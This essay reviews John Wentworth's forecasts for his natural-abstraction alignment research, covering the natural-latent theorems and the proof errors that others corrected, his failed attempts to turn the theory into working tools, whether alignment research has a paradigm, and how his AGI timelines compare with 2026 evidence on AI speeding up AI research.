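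The majority still isn't a natural latent, because it mediates badly. Someone who knows only that heads is more common can learn a lot more about one half of the flips from hearing that the other half was 90% heads. Rounding the estimated bias to the nearest 0.1 mediates better but is less redundant, because the estimates from the two halves will sometimes round to different values. Wentworth and Lorell spent much of 2025 on whether there is always some rounding that nearly matches the original stochastic latent on both mediation and redundancy.

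### A failed proof and its replacement

In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors only a few times larger. It offered a prize for settling the question. Deterministic latents are a narrower class but much easier to work with. If the conjecture held, researchers could use only deterministic latents and lose very little.

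Nobody claimed the prize, and four months later Wentworth and Lorell believed they had solved the problem themselves. They published a theorem about resampling on 21 August 2025. The next day, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* used it to prove the conjecture, and they closed the bounty. They expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward".

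Resampling replaces a latent with a new random value drawn using only one part of the system. In the coin example, if the second half of the flips came up heads 58% of the time, the new latent is a random number near 0.58. The new latent depends on the first half only through the second, so one of the two redundancy conditions holds exactly. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* was supposed to prove that the error on the other condition grows at most ninefold.

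Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty, but it was closed, so they studied the proof instead and found the flaw after about 20 hours. The proof scales every error down until it is tiny, then replaces the usual measure of information with ordinary squared distance. This replacement works only if the ratio of the probabilities being compared is close to 1. Scaling 0.2 and 0.1 down to 0.0002 and 0.0001 makes the difference tiny but leaves the ratio at 2.

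Both pairs of researchers had seen counterexamples on their computers and dismissed them as rounding errors. Gillen spent a full day looking for a bug in his code. He and Harwood then recalculated with much higher precision, and the counterexample remained. Further work produced cases in which the error grows without limit, so no larger constant would make the theorem true.

Wentworth and Lorell accepted the correction and posted their attempts at a repair as they made them. At one point they were more than 80% sure that the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory". The flaw didn't affect the September 2025 paper, because it uses the strict, deterministic form of redundancy from the start and its theorems don't depend on resampling. But they no longer had an argument that the theory loses nothing by this restriction.

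At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the resampling theorem that uses another measure of error, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The original theorem remains false. In January 2026, Harwood and Gillen reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had run tens of hours of automated searches for a counterexample to the main conjecture. In the worst case they found, the best deterministic latent had about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They also nearly proved the conjecture for two yes-or-no variables, each split 50–50. They had no further ideas for the general case, and suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve it in the next year or two.

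A proof of the conjecture took seven months to appear. Lorell (2026) published it on 11 August in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, after about a month of working with AI models. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most C times that of any stochastic latent, where C is the same for every system. The conjecture was therefore right, and the fear of a fatal flaw was too pessimistic.

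The main remaining risk with such a proof is that the formal statement differs from the one people care about. Another researcher had already written a formal version of the conjecture without AI, and he confirmed that Lorell's proof settles it.

How useful the theorem is depends on the constant C. Lorell's first value for C was 1,771, and within weeks he and others had cut it to 698 and then 96. C can't be lower than about 1.948, and numerical searches suggest the true value is around 2.

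In the coin example, the exact bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, half a bit for each half of the flips. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. That guarantee is worthless, because a latent that never changes has an error of only about 3.4 bits, the total information the two halves share. If C were 2, the bound would be 2 bits, which would be useful. At present the theorem helps only when the stochastic latent's error is already extremely small. For example, a total error of 0.001 bits becomes at most 0.096 bits.

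Researchers also haven't learned much from the proof yet. Lorell didn't write it out in prose because he considered it unreadable, and he hopes that a simpler proof will show why the problem was so hard. Under *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, a contributor extended the result to any number of parts, mostly with the help of GPT-5.6, but doubted that the problem was especially important to the wider research programme. Another exchange there showed that a stricter version of the result, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false.

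A second bounty, from May 2025, appears to still be open. The question in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* is whether every system has a largest redundant latent, one that contains all the others, at least approximately. A reader asked about progress in August 2026, and nobody reported any.

### What is still missing

In the 2025 Update of *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that natural latents are arguably "the first core mathematical piece of the future theory". He then listed what the theory still lacks.

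- **Representation.** Natural latents determine which information a mind should keep, but not the form it should take. Wentworth would like to know whether the usual form of technical diagrams, boxes joined by wires, is fully general and, if so, to prove it.
- **High-level laws.** The theory might identify the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as the right variables, but it doesn't give the law that connects them.
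- **Sampling the low level from the high level.** Given the temperature of a gas, someone might want to generate a realistic arrangement of molecules in one small region. They would first need a realistic boundary for that region, and nobody knows how to generate one efficiently.
- **How networks store structure.** Wentworth wants general laws for how patterns in the data end up inside a trained network. He considers this the least understood part.

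Commenters on the update questioned two of these. Diagrams may be common because people can follow only a few interacting causes at a time. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need a vast number of arrows. If that explanation is right, diagrams are common partly because of human limitations, and an AI might not use them.

The other objection concerns singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning that Wentworth expects to need for his work on networks. In its basic form, the theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting of the network, whereas real training moves in small steps between nearby settings. Real training will practically never find a solution made of 1,000 pieces that are useless until all of them are in place, but it has a much better chance if the network can learn the pieces in useful groups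 of 50 or fewer. A theory of what networks store would therefore have to cover the order in which they can learn things.

Chan and colleagues published their own list of gaps in the theory in March 2023. It is a good check on the forecasts because the forecasters didn't choose it.

| Gap in March 2023 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Theorems hold only in infinite limits | Closed for natural latents, which have explicit errors in finite systems |
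| Several central claims lack formal proofs | Largely closed by the 2025 paper and the Lean proof |
| Results depend on how someone divides the system into variables | Open, because the translation theorem assumes a shared division |
| Nothing on how minds represent abstractions | Open, and on Wentworth's own list |
| Nothing on why abstractions come as separate concepts | Partial methods for splitting a summary into components and clusters |
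| No theorem that minds converge on the same abstractions | Open, though natural latents make convergence more plausible |

The division into variables is a bigger problem than it looks, because it can change whether information is redundant. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If someone records the position of each particle, the side is redundant, because either position reveals it. If they record the midpoint and the distance between the particles instead, the redundancy disappears. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory includes no rule for choosing between them.

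The gap about representation affects the translation theorem. Alice's concept could be a function of Bob's and still be impossible to compute from it in practice, just as an encrypted message contains all the information in the original but can't be read without the key. People who want to read an AI's concepts need a translation they can carry out.

It is unclear whether the project has found the first piece of a theory or only a better understanding of simple cases. One commenter on the 2025 Update described the work as "understanding some extremely toy cases a bit better". The commenter thought that asking for a formula for good concepts is like asking for a formula for a strong economy, because both depend on a great many separate ideas, and said that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts. Another commenter strongly disagreed with that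 number and rated Wentworth's alignment philosophy very highly, but wasn't sure that the mathematics was useful.

"Toy" is a fair description of the examples, but not of the theorems, which cover any probability distribution that meets their conditions. In the gas, coin and die examples, the researchers already knew the right answer, and the mathematics confirmed it. "First core piece" is a reasonable name for a definition with a proved guarantee of translation, but whether it is the first piece depends on a theory that doesn't exist yet. A different theory of concepts might also replace natural latents. The Shallow Review lists one candidate alongside them, Sam Eisenstat's condensation.

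### The three-year forecast

The forecast was wrong. By the end of 2024 the core concepts weren't settled, and at the end of 2025 Wentworth was still looking for what he called the next foothold.

The practical work he mixed in with the theory doesn't explain the delay. In 2022 he was working on the maximum-entropy form. By his own account, he spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents, and in 2025 the pair divided their time between natural latents and the search for new theory. Even if several months went to practical work, he had spent more than 3 years on theory by the end of 2025.

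His progress reports were also too optimistic. In December 2022, a year into the forecast, he wrote in *The Plan* that work on the theory had gone considerably faster than expected. He had also described the core theory as "80% nailed down", which Chan and colleagues doubted in March 2023. Nearly three years later, he had what he considered the first core piece.

The most likely explanation is that he changed direction. The theory that looked almost finished in 2022 relied on the maximum-entropy form, whose proof then failed, and he replaced it with a theory built on natural latents. The 80% measured his progress towards the earlier theory, so it is a poor guide to how much work remained, even if it honestly described how things looked at the time.

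AI may speed up the remaining work, as it did in August 2026 with a problem that four people had failed to solve. But Lorell could give that problem to an AI because he knew exactly what he wanted to prove, and nobody has yet stated the theorem for most of the items on the 2025 list. Only about 3 years remain of the full 8-year forecast, which must also cover the practical work.

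## Checking the forecasts about working tools

In *The Plan*, Wentworth expected crossing the theory-practice gap to be most of the work of understanding agency and abstraction. He has tried to cross it at least six times since April 2021, sometimes with Lorell, and hasn't succeeded yet.

### A network that abstracts well

The earliest attempt, Wentworth's *Computing Natural Abstractions* (April 2021), went best. It used an artificial world simple enough for ordinary matrix arithmetic, with 50,000 variables on a flat mesh of triangles. Each variable was a weighted sum of a few of its neighbours plus random noise. The system resembles a solid object whose molecules pull on one another while heat jostles them.

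He picked two distant patches, of 109 and 129 variables, and calculated how each variable in one varied with each variable in the other. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the resulting table into separate patterns and gives the strength of each. The number of patterns with a strength above zero is the number of summary variables needed to carry everything in one patch that is relevant to the other. He counted at most seven, and probably only three. The others were less than a hundred-millionth as strong as the first, small enough to be rounding error.

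When he replaced the second patch with a third, he again needed about three summary variables, and two of them were almost the same as before (correlation of about 0.996). So roughly the same summary of the first patch was useful for both of the other patches, as the hypothesis predicts. The summary also stayed the same size when he enlarged the patch, even though the number of variables along its edge grew.

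This is good evidence for abstractability in one type of system. It can't show whether the summaries match human concepts, because nobody has concepts for the parts of a random network. The method also needs small noise and a system that isn't chaotic, which in practice usually means one with a lot of friction. That rules out the gas in a box, Wentworth's favourite example.

### Why chaos defeated the linear method

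Wentworth hoped to get around this with local linear approximation. A small region of a complicated system behaves almost linearly, just as a short piece of a curve looks almost straight. He planned to measure how quickly nearby trajectories separate in each region, a rate called the Lyapunov exponent, and use that rate to work out which information chaos destroys.

Two simple rules show why this fails. Both start with a number between 0 and 1 and double it at each step. The second rule then drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 1.4 and then 0.4.

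1. Up close, the rules are the same. Both double the gap between two nearby numbers at each step, so both have the same Lyapunov exponent.
2. Suppose an observer knows the starting number to nine decimal places. After 30 steps, either rule has multiplied the uncertainty by 2³⁰, or about a billion, so the observer now knows the number only to within about 1.
3. Under the first rule, the number could have ended up anywhere between 0 and a billion, so knowing it to within 1 is still very precise. Under the second rule, it has to be between 0 and 1, so the observer knows nothing.
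4. The information disappears because the second rule keeps bringing distant numbers back together. An observer who looks only at how small gaps grow will never notice this.

Chaotic systems in general behave like the second rule. A trajectory follows a long loop and eventually returns very close to where it started. The abstraction Wentworth was looking for is the information that survives this loop. A linear approximation of a small region can't reveal that information, because the loop lies outside the region. In the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he called the whole approach "a nonstarter".

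Wentworth may not have had to give up on experiments at that point. A commenter on the Alignment Forum replied to him that plenty of useful systems aren't chaotic, and suggested linear systems with feedback loops as a middle step, but he went back to theory instead. The suggestion seems right, because such systems would have given him practice in building a tool, even though they wouldn't have solved the problem of gases.

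By September he had a new approach, in which a program would look for the exact constraints of the Telephone Theorem by solving equations. This is much easier than averaging over the noise, so he felt "very close" to a program that could extract abstractions from a simulation. But his forecast depended mostly on unfinished mathematics. He still had to find out what form the constraints take and prove his general formula for abstractions, for which he had only rough arguments. Then he had to devise efficient algorithms and test them.

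### The Game of Life and handwritten digits

Wentworth reported in *The Plan – 2022 Update* that the efficient algorithms he had hoped to have by the middle of the year "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had also both tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, which "basically did not work". This is discouraging because the Game of Life is a very easy test. Its rules are simple, the program has access to every cell, and people readily pick out objects such as gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. The update gives no details of the attempts, so an outsider can't tell whether the theory or the code was at fault.

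His other experiments used small neural networks and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. He first tried to match what two of these networks had learned by working out how small changes to the training images would alter each network. A few images that a network got wrong, or only just got right, dominated the results.

He then switched to a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. He calculated how every pixel would change if he nudged each input number, and picked out the combinations of nudges with the largest effects. These are "local" abstractions because they describe only small changes around one image. The 2022 Update almost certainly refers to this experiment when it says that calculating local abstractions in an image generator "worked quite well".

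Even so, the result was weak evidence for the theory. Wentworth described it elsewhere as a rough test, not a check of carefully derived predictions, and it revealed little about how the network worked inside. He hadn't written up the experiment when he reported its success.

Wentworth missed the deadline partly for lack of time. He accepted almost every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of 2022, which he later regretted, and he also spent time training new researchers. But running an experiment and exploring the results took him at most a couple of weeks. He wrote that he had what he needed from the experiments for the moment and was waiting on theory again, so a few more free weeks probably wouldn't have produced the algorithms. His next step was to implement the algorithms implied by the maximum-entropy form, but the proof of that form had failed within a few months.

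### The image editor

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell were using natural latents instead. *The Plan – 2023 Version* describes how they tested ideas in conversation before writing any code. In one set of cases, they looked at how the mathematics would apply to a moving rigid object, described first as a set of connected particles and then as a grid of cells that light up wherever the object is. They also coded a few toy cases, including simulations of chemicals that react as they spread.

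In about October 2023, Wentworth and Lorell moved on to Stable Diffusion, a full-sized image generator, to try to build an image editor. The user would change a natural latent inside the network, and the picture would change in a way that made sense to a person. For example, one person's head might move while the rest of the picture stayed the same. Other people had built similar editors, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would match human concepts more closely.

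They called their approach a "speedrun". At each step they tried the easiest and crudest option, in case the gap between theory and practice was narrow. Wentworth thought it probably wasn't, but expected to learn something useful from a failure. After 3 to 4 months the editor did not work very well, and they had learned almost nothing. He and Lorell now consider the project "a pretty major mistake".

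The shortcuts may explain why they learned so little. When a project that combines many crude choices fails, the cause could be any of those choices or the theory itself. An older, much simpler test by Wentworth was more informative. He took a published set of equations for how *E. coli* bacteria steer towards food and searched them for a simple probabilistic model of the world. The answer was numerically very unstable because his definition didn't pin down a single model. That test also failed, but he learned that his definition was missing some constraints.

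Wentworth forecast that the image work would "probably" become a simple product if it succeeded. At that point, the project had been running for a couple of months and was at least half over. The project didn't succeed, so the forecast shouldn't count for or against him.

### Pixels or words

Most interpretability researchers study language models. Wentworth considers this a mistake, because text is already a human description of the world. If a language model has a pattern linking the words "human" and "dog", a researcher still has to work out what that pattern implies about real humans and dogs. A similar pattern in an image generator shows more directly where dogs tend to be in relation to people.

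Commenters on Wentworth's 2024 plan weren't convinced. An image records a flat grid of colours from one angle in one kind of light, whereas in text a writer has already turned all that into the word "chair". Wentworth agreed that text comes with this work done, but said the work is one of the main things he wants to understand. That is a good reason to test a theory of abstraction on images, but a less persuasive reason to use them if the aim is to get a useful tool soon.

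Another commenter had heard from interpretability researchers that more of their techniques work on larger and more capable language models, though someone else doubted this. If so, tests on small image networks could make a sound theory look worse than it is. One suggestion was to try the method on a vastly oversized image model, which would need a lot of computing power.

### Fluids and a second image project

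In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. When engineers simulate a fluid at several scales, they have to choose which averages to track at each scale. Wentworth hoped the theory could find the right averages automatically, and that a simulator built this way would make all existing ones obsolete. By the end of the year, the work had produced nothing notable.

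Two open problems in *The Plan – 2025 Update* suggest why. A fluid simulator needs high-level laws and a way to fill in realistic small-scale detail, and the theory doesn't yet provide either.

At the end of 2024, Wentworth and Lorell were working on another project with an image generator, and Wentworth said they might write about it later. The 2025 Update mentions no tool, product or result from it. They may have unpublished partial results. But a product was meant to get feedback from users, so they would have had a strong reason to announce one that worked.

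Wentworth and Lorell's published work since then has been theoretical, and in one respect it has moved away from practice. They used stochastic natural latents in an earlier paper because they wanted results general enough to apply to real systems, but the 2025 paper uses only deterministic ones. Other researchers ran computer searches for counterexamples in 2025 and 2026, but none of these searches involved a trained network.

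As of December 2026, nobody, including outsiders, appears to have published a successful demonstration of natural latents on a trained network or a realistic simulation. *An Ontology of Representations*, an outside paper published in February 2026, disputes the idea that capable minds must arrive at the same concepts, but it relies on argument and doesn't test natural latents.

### The standard rose between 2022 and 2024

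A reader of the 2024 plan said the 2022 image experiment had worked "quite well" while the editor had failed, and asked whether the two were comparable. Wentworth replied that the degree of success was "about on par" and that "our bar was just quite a lot higher this time around". In 2022 he had been satisfied if he could "move any stuff in any natural way at all", whereas with the editor he and Lorell wanted to be able to move one person's head.

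Setting a higher standard was reasonable, because nobody would pay for an editor that makes natural-looking but arbitrary changes. Stable Diffusion is also far more complicated than a small network that draws digits, so the same degree of success with it may be a modest advance.

Readers in 2022 had no way of knowing how little success Wentworth meant by "quite well". The phrase sounded like a step towards the missing algorithms, but two years later he described a similar degree of success as not working very well. Tracking progress from year to year therefore requires a fixed standard rather than his verdicts on his own experiments. Both experiments fail the standard proposed earlier for the algorithms, which calls for several realistic simulations. Even under a looser standard that accepts a single non-linear system, the digit generator is a doubtful pass, because the experiment found only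 local abstractions and Wentworth hadn't made his results public.

### How late are the algorithms?

Wentworth forecast the algorithms on 10 December 2021, and the last date that would have fitted his forecast was 30 June 2022, 202 days later. By 5 December 2026, 1,821 days had passed. The wait so far is therefore

1,821 / 202 ≈ 9

times as long as he forecast. Starting from April 2021, when he gave himself six months to develop tools for the same purpose, the ratio is about 11.

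The ratio of 9 is a minimum because the algorithms don't exist yet. It rises by 1 every 202 days, whether or not anyone is working on them, and would be about 15 if they were ready at the end of 2029.

If Wentworth has dropped the milestone, there is no final ratio. He had dropped one version of it by March 2023, when the algorithms based on the maximum-entropy form had lost their justification and the ratio was a little over 2. The broader goal of a program that extracts abstractions lasted longer. The image editor was another way of pursuing it, and he has never said he has given it up. The ratio of 9 is right for someone who has been waiting for any such program, but it would be unfair to treat it as the overrun on a single, unchanging project.

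Calendar time also overstates the practical work. The 2022 experiments took a few weeks in total, the editor 3 to 4 months and the fluids work several weeks. That adds up to roughly half a year by the end of 2024, not counting the second image project, whose length isn't public. So Wentworth's mistake was to think that the theory was nearly ready to be turned into algorithms. He hasn't put nine times the expected effort into writing them.

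One late algorithm doesn't justify applying the same ratio to his other forecasts, for example by reading a forecast of 5 years as 45.

The forecast that the algorithms would exist by mid-2022 failed. He spent the six months of 2021 on the project as planned, but it didn't produce tools that worked on realistic simulations, and the "very close" program never appeared. Together these count as one large miss. The forecast that engineers would apply the algorithms to interpretability is still open, because the algorithms don't exist yet.

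### "Pretty on-par"

At the end of 2024, a commenter asked Wentworth how the difficulty of crossing the theory-practice gap compared with his expectations. He answered that it had been "pretty on-par".

Compared with his forecasts from 2021, this is clearly wrong, because three years later he still had no program to demonstrate.

However, the commenter had quoted the 2022 Update and asked about the period since then. By December 2022 Wentworth had missed the deadline, described practical progress as "mildly slower than expected", and published an estimate of 5 years for crossing the gap. He gave no new date for the algorithms. The editor's failure in 2024 did not surprise him, because he had never thought the speedrun was likely to work. His answer therefore fits his 2022 expectations, but those were so loose that almost any outcome short of a quick success would have fit them.

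The 5-year figure is a better test because it is a definite amount of work. If the practical work up to the end of 2024 came to about half a year, and the second image project took as much as a full year after that, about three and a half years of work remain. The 8-year forecast ends in about three years. So even if the theory were finished today, Wentworth and Lorell would have to finish the practical work somewhat faster than the 5-year figure implies.

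## Checking the forecasts about the research field and the arrival of AGI

Wentworth hadn't planned to do all of this work with only one colleague. In 2021 he predicted that alignment research would have a paradigm in about five years, and he hoped that progress would then speed up a lot. He thought there was time for this because his median date for AGI was at least ten years away.

### Does alignment research have a paradigm?

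The paradigm forecast falls due on 10 December 2026. In *The Plan*, Wentworth said he thought researchers didn't know which questions were most important, which approximations work, what they could safely ignore, or how to split the problem into parts. People who launch satellites have answers to all of these questions and can trust them to hold for the next launch. A paradigm for alignment would mean having answers that reliable. He based his estimate of about five years on "eyeballing" the rate of progress and a gut feeling about how close the ideas were.

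He described two likely routes. Researchers might get a thermometer for abstractions, or they might prove a few big selection theorems and test them on bacteria and neural networks. Neither has happened, but he allowed for other routes, so checking the forecast requires looking at the field as a whole.

In December 2022 Wentworth thought he could already see the paradigm's general shape. He wrote that the alignment theorists Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had arrived at roughly the same problem as him by early 2022, and that interpretability researchers were approaching it through experiments. Some of this evidence was thin. When a reader asked which of Garrabrant's work he meant, Wentworth said that Garrabrant hadn't published much on the topic yet and that the two hadn't caught up for a while. Another reader pointed out that Christiano's group relied on heuristics where Wentworth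 wanted exact definitions, so they could be working on the same problem without sharing tools for solving it.

Researchers still disagree about very basic things. Under the 2025 update to *The Plan*, a commenter called retargeting the search to human values nonsensical, because a mind's values are spread messily throughout it. The commenter imagined editing a person to spend 50 years on a desert island working on one problem in number theory. The person would keep wondering why they were doing this, and removing their ability to wonder would probably also ruin them as a mathematician, since mathematicians need to ask open-ended questions. Someone else replied that people can easily make plans for goals they don't hold, which suggests that the planning machinery is easy to redirect. After a few hours' thought, the first commenter was slightly more hopeful about retargeting to well-defined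 research problems. People who shared a paradigm would probably agree on whether retargeting a search was worth trying, even if they disagreed about how to do it.

One comment thread is weak evidence about a whole field. A better test would be to ask researchers from about 20 groups, separately, which problems matter most and what would count as solving them. If there were a paradigm, their answers would largely match, and they would regularly build on one another's results. The forecast can be scored without that survey, though, because Wentworth himself had "largely given up" on the hope by the end of 2024. The forecast is a miss, unless a paradigm appears in the next year or so and whoever checks it reads "~5 years" loosely.

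His fallback forecast was that he would at least have a workable paradigm himself. This came closer to being right, though he has only a promising start to one. His definition has led to a series of theorems, other people have corrected and extended them, and he can list the next problems. But he had hoped to be testing key questions by experiment at this point, and at the end of 2025 he didn't know what the next foothold would look like.

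### What interpretability researchers took up

Wentworth guessed there was a 40% chance that, by December 2024 at the latest, the field would mainly be working on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He expected more proposals for aligning an AI by reading and writing its concepts directly, and fewer elaborate training schemes.

Interpretability did grow, and researchers took up part of what Wentworth wanted. One popular method breaks a network's activity into "sparse features", patterns of which only a few are active at a time. The method finds these patterns from data, so researchers no longer have to assume that each neuron stands for a concept. Wentworth agreed in 2024 that sparse patterns are common in the world, but thought they were probably far from a complete list of what networks represent.

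Most researchers didn't take up Wentworth's larger idea, which was to work out mathematically what structures exist in the world and then look for them in the network. In 2022 he had expected them to adopt it fairly quickly, because their experiments gave them fast feedback. In 2024 he complained that they asked what networks contain when they needed to ask what those contents represent. A commenter who works on interpretability replied that checking whether an AI would kill people was "way too advanced for where we're at". In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that most interpretability work wasn't particularly relevant even to his own research on the insides of networks.

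The field as a whole didn't converge on interpretability either. At the end of 2024, many alignment researchers were testing how models behave, improving how companies train them, or designing safeguards for models that might be untrustworthy. None of this requires decoding a network's internal language. To settle the question, someone could sort the people who published alignment research in 2024 by main topic and check whether more than half worked on interpretability.

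This counts only slightly against Wentworth, because he thought convergence was less likely than not. The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. His 40% forecast scores 0.4² = 0.16, while a 50% forecast would score 0.25.

Wentworth didn't explain why he had given up on a paradigm. The most likely reason is that interpretability had grown a lot without giving him the help he was counting on. Most of the new work was on language models, which he considered a mistake, and he and Lorell were left to work on the theory of abstraction themselves. He now expected useful contributions only from a smaller group of people working on narrower projects.

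### AGI estimates from 2021 to 2024

Around 2014, a professor asked Wentworth what he thought of deep learning. Wentworth said it looked like earlier waves of excitement about AI and would end in another AI winter. Transformers arrived in 2017, before the excitement had died down. In *The Plan*, he wrote that a winter still wouldn't shock him, but he admitted that the reasoning behind such predictions had a poor recent record.

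A year later he explained that he had chosen 10 to 15 years partly because he expected the next advance as big as the transformer to be harder to find. He kept his technical reasons private so as not to help anyone find it. He also considered several ways that AGI could come sooner:

- The next big advance could be imminent. Transformers had come about five years after the deep learning wave began, and by 2022 another five years had passed.
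- Someone could connect many GPT-style models that became more intelligent by talking to one another, as humans did through culture. He gave this about 5–10%.
- Companies could reach AGI just by building larger models, though he expected a new advance well before that.

Altogether he put 20–30% on AGI in about five years, which means around the end of 2027.

By the end of 2024 his estimates had moved further apart. He expected AGI in 2 to 3 years if reasoning models like o1 and o3 could reach criticality, and in about 10 years, probably with an AI winter soon, if they couldn't. He leaned towards the slower case and thought people were far too excited about these models.

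The predicted AI winter didn't come, because customers' spending on AI kept growing quickly through a few months of doubt among commentators. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at 8-fold a year in 2026. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes a period of scepticism about short timelines in 2025, which reversed in early 2026. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

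Wentworth predicted a winter only for the slower case, so strictly we can't score that forecast until we know which case we are in. But at least one of his forecasts is wrong. Either these models will reach criticality, contrary to his median guess, or they won't, and the winter he thought likely in that case didn't happen.

### How the estimates look in late 2026

The best public evidence about which case is true comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. They found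 no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from increasing over the next year.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. Once he allows for this, AI's own share falls below half.

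Anthropic has set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its investigation, concluded from the report that the company had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

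This is still short of criticality, which requires AI to improve itself without human help. Owen and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tested something close to that in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for slower training. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the published method during training also failed to match it. So the latest AI greatly speeds up human researchers but can't yet replace them.

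The faster of Wentworth's two cases now looks much more likely than he thought. Its deadline falls between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Extrapolations like this often fail, but other forecasters had already shortened their timelines before METR's report came out. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, moved his median for AI that can fully replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

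None of Wentworth's AGI forecasts has definitely failed, but his 2021 median and his 10-year figure from 2024 both look several years too late. His 20–30% probability of AGI by about the end of 2027 has held up best, because it gave substantial weight to a short timeline when his median was much longer. People may later disagree about whether the models of 2026 still count as "o1/o3-style", since he allowed only for the next generation of base model. A checker should decide that before any model reaches criticality.

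### What the 3–4x multiplier implies

In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell estimated that they needed to be 3 to 4 times as productive to feel basically on track. If "on track" means finishing just as AGI arrives, the work would take 3 to 4 times as long as the time available at their 2024 pace. For example, if AGI were 10 years away, the work would take 30 to 40 years.

This is a lot more than the 8-year forecast, which had only 5 years left at the time. The two estimates may cover different amounts of work. When Wentworth made the 8-year forecast, he expected a new paradigm to bring in many other researchers. By 2024 he assumed he and Lorell would have to do much more of the work themselves.

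By the end of 2026 they will have done 2 more years of the work if their pace hasn't changed, which leaves 28 to 38. The speed-up they need from then on depends on when AGI arrives:

| AGI arrives at the end of | Years left | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 8 | 3.5–4.8x |
| 2031 | 5 | 5.6–7.6x |
| 2029 | 3 | 9–13x |
| 2027 | 1 | 28–38x |

The exact figures are unreliable because they all depend on one rough guess, but they do show how quickly the required gain grows as the timeline shortens. A threefold gain would nearly have been enough on the 10-year timeline, but it is far too little if AGI comes before 2030.

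The product that was meant to help Wentworth and Lorell reach a gain of 3 to 4 times doesn't exist. A commenter on the 2025 update to *The Plan* quoted the estimate and said the pair didn't seem to be making much progress relative to it, though the commenter hadn't followed their work closely since mid-2024.

### Could AI provide the speed-up?

AI systems now prove major theorems, and Lorell used AI to settle in about a month a conjecture that had defeated four people. Anthropic's experience suggests that even larger gains are possible. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the company's overall progress, it must have sped up its researchers by much more:

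1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. To double the total, researchers have to find algorithmic improvements about 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. The easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up, so the figure today may be around 10.

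Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. Theorists need hardly any computing power for experiments, so if their own work sped up tenfold, nearly all of that speedup would turn into progress. That would be enough for AGI in 2031, and perhaps even in 2029.

AI doesn't speed up every kind of work equally. Anthropic's programmers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a METR note (2026), Thomas Kwa estimates that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, which is well short of 8 times because coding is only part of the job. He says that some of his colleagues disagree with his model. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI as strongest on big software jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A proof in Lean is also easy to check once someone has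 decided what to prove.

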